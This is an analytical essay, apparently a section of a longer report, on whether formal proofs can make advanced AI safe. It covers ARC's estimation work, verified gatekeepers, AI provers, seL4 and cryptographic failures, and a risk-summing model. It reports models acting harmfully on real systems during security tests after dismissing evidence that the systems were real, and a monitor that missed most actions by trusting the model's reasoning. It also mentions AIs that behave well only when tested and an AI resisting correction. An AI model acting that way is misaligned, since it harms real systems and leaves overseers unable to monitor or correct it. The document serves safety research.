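ARC's rule is never to assume that a network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. If a network returns 1 on 100 random inputs, ordinary sampling suggests that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate would use those 100 results but would not extend them to other inputs without a reason based on the network's structure. This could help with an AI that behaves well only when it is being tested.

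ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, such estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. In 2025 it achieved this for several problems involving random mathematical objects and made partial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then proved a result for networks with random weights.

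The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the activations and how they vary together. For wide enough networks and small errors, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which matter most for safety.

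Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026, *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands handles three numbers and has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into a network that handles ten numbers and has 432 parameters, but cannot yet estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling can. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling's efficiency on most of its larger examples.

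Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that this work depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also expects to have to watch a network during training, since analyzing only the finished network could fail. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that weights scrambled this way would defeat analysis of the finished network.

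An estimate could partly replace the proof Yudkowsky wanted. If the true chance of damage to an AI's goals were 10⁻¹⁸ per rewrite, the goals would almost certainly survive a billion rewrites. But the same hidden connection between conditions could make all billion estimates wrong at once. ARC, too, needs a formal definition of what it is estimating. Its overview describes the question of what to align an AI to as the most neglected part of its agenda.

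### A verified part and a learned part

Designers could avoid proving much about the network by putting it inside a system they can verify. MIRI suggested in 2013 that early general AIs might have a hierarchy of components, with only the top layer of control designed to be formally verified. The verified part could act as a gatekeeper that checks the learned part's output, or it could use the learned part's predictions to make the choice itself.

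Suppose the ambulance-dispatch program gets its probabilities from a neural network. An ordinary search, a few dozen lines long, uses the network to estimate the chance of arriving in time by each route and picks the route with the highest estimate. Proving this is about as easy as the proof about the list routine. The theorem also remains true however often engineers retrain the network, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

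This would be an internal guarantee, but a narrow one, because whatever supplies the scores effectively determines the choice. A network biased towards the ring road could lower its score for the bridge from 0.9 to 0.6, and the search would then pick the ring road, at 0.7, while still satisfying its theorem.

The theorem covers more of the system if the network has a smaller role. If the network only estimates traffic speeds, the map, the list of routes and the definition of a timely arrival are all in code that people can read. Engineers could also use bound propagation to prove that the network's estimates stay within sensible limits. But if the network generates the routes, predicts their results and scores them, the verified search only compares those scores.

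Many of today's AI agents are close to this second design. Ordinary code passes messages between a language model and its tools, and the model decides what to do. Engineers could verify the code and prove, for instance, that the agent cannot send an email without permission. Such a proof is useful, but it only establishes limits on the agent's actions and doesn't show what its aims are.

### What AI theorem provers change

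AI has made long proofs much easier to find, as Alpöge's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. The mathematician Terence Tao reports another case in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Their proof also has a version that a computer can check.

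AI is also speeding up work on verification and alignment theory. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create vibecheck in two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. Christiano writes that ARC's researchers already use AI extensively and that ARC wants to automate as much of its work as possible. Wentworth and Lorell's repaired theorem on natural latents is machine-checked. Li lists AI alignment among the intended applications of the expected-utility theorem in Lean, though that theorem is about preferences, not any particular program.

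For code that people write, the hard part is now mostly stating the property to be proved. An AI prover could probably verify the dispatch program's search in minutes, but people would still have to decide what its score should measure.

A trained network presents two further problems. One is that the statement developers want to prove may be false. In the chess puzzles, the network found the winning move and then played another, so no prover could show that it always acts on what its search finds. Developers would have to change the network until the statement was true. Some already train networks to be easier to verify, but only for properties such as recognising a slightly altered picture.

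The other is that a true statement may have no short proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 word-pieces, so a proof cannot cover them one by one. It has to use some regularity in the weights, as Gross and colleagues' proofs did. AI provers may be very good at finding regularities, since much of mathematicians' work is finding the right intermediate results. But mathematicians' theorems usually concern things with short definitions, and a theorem about a language model would concern billions or trillions of weights. If the model's behaviour depends on many small effects with no pattern, even a perfect prover would find only long proofs or weak limits.

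The claim that only the statement to be proved is now missing is therefore right about hand-written code but too optimistic about trained networks. Researchers still need the statement before they can prove it, and provers can help them find it. When someone proposes a formal definition of trying, an AI could quickly look for a proof that the reflex, or a program that ignores its inputs, also satisfies it. Researchers could then discard bad definitions in days rather than years. Somebody would still have to judge whether the remaining definitions capture what people want.

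### What would settle the question

The networks that play Sokoban would make a good test, since plans have already been found in their activations. Researchers could formally define what it means for such a network to choose the best plan it has represented, then try to prove that it does so on at least 99% of all levels of a given size. If the network doesn't meet that threshold, they could retrain it and try again. They could then repeat this with larger networks to see how quickly the proofs grow.

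A theorem about a much larger system would be a realistic goal if proof length grew roughly in proportion to network size and the limits stayed tight. If proof length grew exponentially even with the best AI provers, designers would have to rely on estimates or on a small verified part of the system. ARC's attempt to explain its 432-parameter network tests whether estimates can work. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

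## How much safety an internal guarantee gives

Even if researchers overcome all these difficulties and prove Yudkowsky's theorem for an advanced AI, harm could still occur in at least six ways. The table gives an example of each for a water controller with such a proof.

| Cause of harm | Example | Status of the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong criterion | The utility function rewards a steady sensor reading, whether or not the town has water | Still true |
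| False belief | The world-model gives a cracked pipe a 99% chance of being sound | Still true |
| Interference | A vandal breaks the main pipe | Still true |
| Lack of power | The controller foresees a flood but has no valve that could stop it | Still true |
| Faulty hardware | A flipped bit turns "hold" into "release" | True of the program, but the machine no longer follows it |
| Faulty proof | The checker accepted an invalid step | Possibly false from the start |

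### Internally and physically Friendly

Goertzel's *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* separates internal from physical Friendliness and gives an extreme example. Aliens might annihilate any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ over 1000. In that case, building an AI that intelligent would get everyone on the planet killed, "through no fault of its own", even if its aims were provably excellent.

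A defender of the theorem can reply that no design could promise more. The aliens react to the AI's intelligence, whatever its goals, so an external guarantee would not save the planet either unless the world-model used in the proof included the aliens. Goertzel partly agreed, and thought it probably made sense for proofs about the physical world to assume such cases away, as long as people stated the assumption.

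The reply is fair for dangers that nobody could foresee, but a cracked pipe can be foreseen. The internal guarantee doesn't cover floods, whereas a gatekeeper with an accurate model of the pipe could guarantee something about them. Goertzel was interested in internal Friendliness mainly as a step toward physical Friendliness, and he doubted that any proof of physical Friendliness could be final. He pointed out that someone in the 1800s could have used the accepted laws of physics to prove nuclear weapons impossible.

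Goertzel mentioned one setting in which an internal guarantee would come close to guaranteeing people's safety. If an AI shared a large computer with uploaded humans, everything that happened to those people would happen inside the computer, so a theorem about the computer could also cover their welfare. However, someone outside could still attack the computer.

### What "provable" means in cryptography

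Cryptographers have decades of experience with guarantees that hold only under certain conditions. Rabin's theorem ties the security of his encryption to the difficulty of factoring, but MIRI notes that nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If someone found a fast way to factor, the encryption would be useless even though the theorem would still be true.

Attackers also do things that the formal model leaves out. Besides Rivest's trick of getting the user to decrypt a chosen message, MIRI describes an attack that Bleichenbacher published in 1998 on an early version of RSA, another encryption system. The attack exploited the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers work out secrets by measuring a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off.

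Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature was easy to break, because a four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Most mathematical errors do less damage. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many cases in which a published proof was wrong but the theorem was true. For example, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers before publication, and all but one could be repaired. Errors probably do more damage in cryptography because attackers look for false theorems.

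Machine checking removes most errors of this kind. A checker would have rejected the faulty step in the signature proof, for example. But it doesn't help if a premise is unproved or the model is incomplete. The developers of seL4, the verified microkernel, say the assumptions behind its proof are much more likely to cause problems than the proof itself.

### Two premises that failed in 2026

Computer scientists often cannot prove that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is at least as hard as another problem that no one has found a faster way to solve. One popular choice was 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis put the lowest possible exponent at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of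 points in a network.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, which ruled out any reduction in the power, however small. It lowered the power from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. The algorithm may never be practical, because it has enormous overheads and the lower power alone would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

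The theorems that connected other problems to these two are still correct. Many problems turned out to be easier, because a fast method for 3SUM also gives a fast method for any problem that reduces to it. Other problems were only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, and the theorems no longer give evidence that these are hard. For example, it is now an open question whether a computer can find three points on a line, among n points in a plane, in time proportional to n raised to a power below 2. Results that rest on a different hypothesis, about satisfying logical formulas, are unaffected. The following month, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave another fast method for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

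An argument that an AI is safe could lose a premise in the same way. It might rely on both the internal guarantee and the premise that the AI's beliefs are accurate enough. If the beliefs turned out not to be accurate enough, the guarantee would still hold, but the argument would no longer show that the AI is safe. The evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis was that human researchers had failed for decades to find a substantially faster method, and then an AI found one. Human failure to break a safeguard is similarly weak evidence that a more capable AI could not break it.

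### What proof has delivered for seL4

seL4 is the best guide to how reliable a theorem about a real program can be. Besides the proof that its code meets its specification, theorems for some configurations show that one program running on the kernel cannot change another's data, or learn its secrets, without authorisation. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the proof about secrets now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser (2026) notes that the verification applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

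seL4's clean record since 2009 covers about 10,000 lines of verified code. It is tempting to contrast this with Linux, in which OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws that let a program gain privileges it should not have, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. But Linux has more than 40 million lines. At the same rate, 10,000 lines would contain about a quarter of one such flaw, so finding none would be unremarkable. The fairer comparison is with the unverified parts of seL4 itself, where the same team did find defects.

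A critical fault in the seL4 kernel came to light in July 2026. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the fault, which was in how the kernel maintained its caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of data. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The fault was in every earlier version, including verified configurations. Klein and colleagues had listed cache management among their assumptions in 2009, so the theorem was still true even though the kernel could crash. The next release followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems fixed in that release.

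The processor can also behave differently from its model. Coopersmith (2026) points out on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploited processor behaviour that the models left out. seL4's developers know that their hardware model omits some channels through which secrets can leak, such as the timing of operations. Sison (2026) describes work towards a proof that the kernel blocks timing channels, which would still assume that the hardware supplies certain operations.

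The same pattern appears in lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that testing with heavy use of Claude ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads a file's header. Nobody had proved anything about that code, and it would try to reserve as much memory as an untrusted file specified (kirancodes.me).

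These cases are good evidence that proof can almost eliminate errors in the code it covers. They also suggest that a list of assumptions is valuable, because people can use it to look for the remaining faults. For an AI, though, the list would include the criterion and the beliefs, which are much harder to inspect than a few hundred lines of assembly code.

### When the beliefs are false

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models acted on real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

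Anthropic withdrew that explanation after studying the incidents further and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Had that been the whole explanation, the incidents would have been a clear case of harm from a false belief, which an AI could also cause while satisfying Yudkowsky's theorem perfectly.

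In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Another model did recognise that its target was real, but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack.

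If a theorem proved that the AI's beliefs follow from a stated prior by Bayes' rule, the AI could not discount evidence just because it was inconvenient for its task. But the prior might be badly wrong. For example, Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation.

Suppose an AI starts out 99.9% confident that its surroundings are simulated, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if they are real. Bayes' rule lowers its confidence only to about 91%. Whether it should carry on then depends on how its utility function scores the outcomes. If success in a simulation scores 1, harming a real system scores −100 and stopping scores 0, carrying on has an expected utility of about −8, so the AI stops. If harming a real system scores −1 instead, it carries on. A theorem that the AI maximises expected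 utility would be true in both cases.

People may also fail to catch the false belief. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anyone who wanted to prove a theorem about what a model does "given its beliefs" would have to answer that question first.

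### Adding up the risks

Some invented numbers help to show how much the theorem contributes. Suppose that, over an AI's lifetime, there is a 5% chance that its criterion is wrong enough to cause a catastrophe, a 3% chance that a false belief causes one, and a 0.1% chance that a hardware fault or an error in the proof does. The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than their sum:

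5% + 3% + 0.1% = 8.1%

This limit holds no matter how the causes are related. If they are independent, the figure is 7.9%, and if they overlap as much as possible, it is 5%. Interference by others and lack of power would add to the total.

The theorem's main effect is to remove a risk that the sum leaves out, that the AI will pursue something other than its criterion. An AI without the theorem might never have had the intended aim, or might lose it in a rewrite. For an AI with the theorem, this can happen only through the faults that make up the 0.1%. The theorem does not reduce the 5%, and it reduces the 3% only if it also constrains how the AI forms its beliefs.

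The next table covers only rewrites, again with an error rate of one per million changes. It is based on the assumptions that the unproved AI starts with the intended aim and that ruined goals always lead to catastrophe. It leaves out hardware faults in the unproved AI.

| Number of unproved changes | Chance that the goals are ruined | Limit on total risk without the theorem | Limit with the theorem |
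| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 71% | 8.1% |

After a thousand changes, the proof has made no difference. At about 83,000, the risk of ruined goals overtakes the combined risk from the criterion and false beliefs. Beyond that point, the theorem helps more than anything designers could do about those other two risks. The theorem would also be very valuable for a trained network whose aims nobody knew. If there were a 50% chance that training had produced the wrong aim, the limit without the theorem would be 58% before the AI had made any changes to itself.

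Once designers have the theorem, improving it further achieves little. Halving the chance of a hardware or proof error would lower the limit from 8.1% to 8.05%, while halving the chance of a wrong criterion would lower it to 5.6%. Using Yudkowsky's figure of a 90% chance that the criterion matches human intentions would double the chance of a wrong criterion to 10% and raise the limit to 13.1%.

A theorem might change the 5%. Designers have to write the criterion down before they can prove anything about it, which gives people a chance to find mistakes in it. But an AI that provably keeps its criterion will keep a bad one too, and it may resist correction unless the criterion favours accepting it. If people would otherwise have had years to notice and repair the mistake, the preservation clause could make things worse. The clause is much easier to justify for an AI that will soon be too powerful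 to correct anyway.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could replace the invented numbers with measured ones for small systems by building two versions of an agent, one with a proved search and preservation clause and one without. They could run both for many generations in the same realistic environment and record the cause of every serious failure. If most failures of the unproved version came from goal drift or searches that optimized for the wrong thing, the theorem would be very valuable. If both versions failed about equally often because of bad criteria and false beliefs, researchers would do better to work on improving the criteria and beliefs.

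To identify the cause, researchers need experiments like Anthropic's, which change the evidence and test whether the behaviour changes too. If an agent stops as soon as it learns the truth, it was probably acting on a false belief. If it continues, it probably has either a criterion that gives the harm too little weight or a search that does not follow its criterion.

Measurements on small agents would still leave the figures for a much more capable AI uncertain. Such an AI might have far more accurate beliefs, which would reduce the risk from false beliefs, but it would also be better at finding actions that score highly under a faulty criterion. Researchers could at least check how each kind of failure changes as the agents become more capable.
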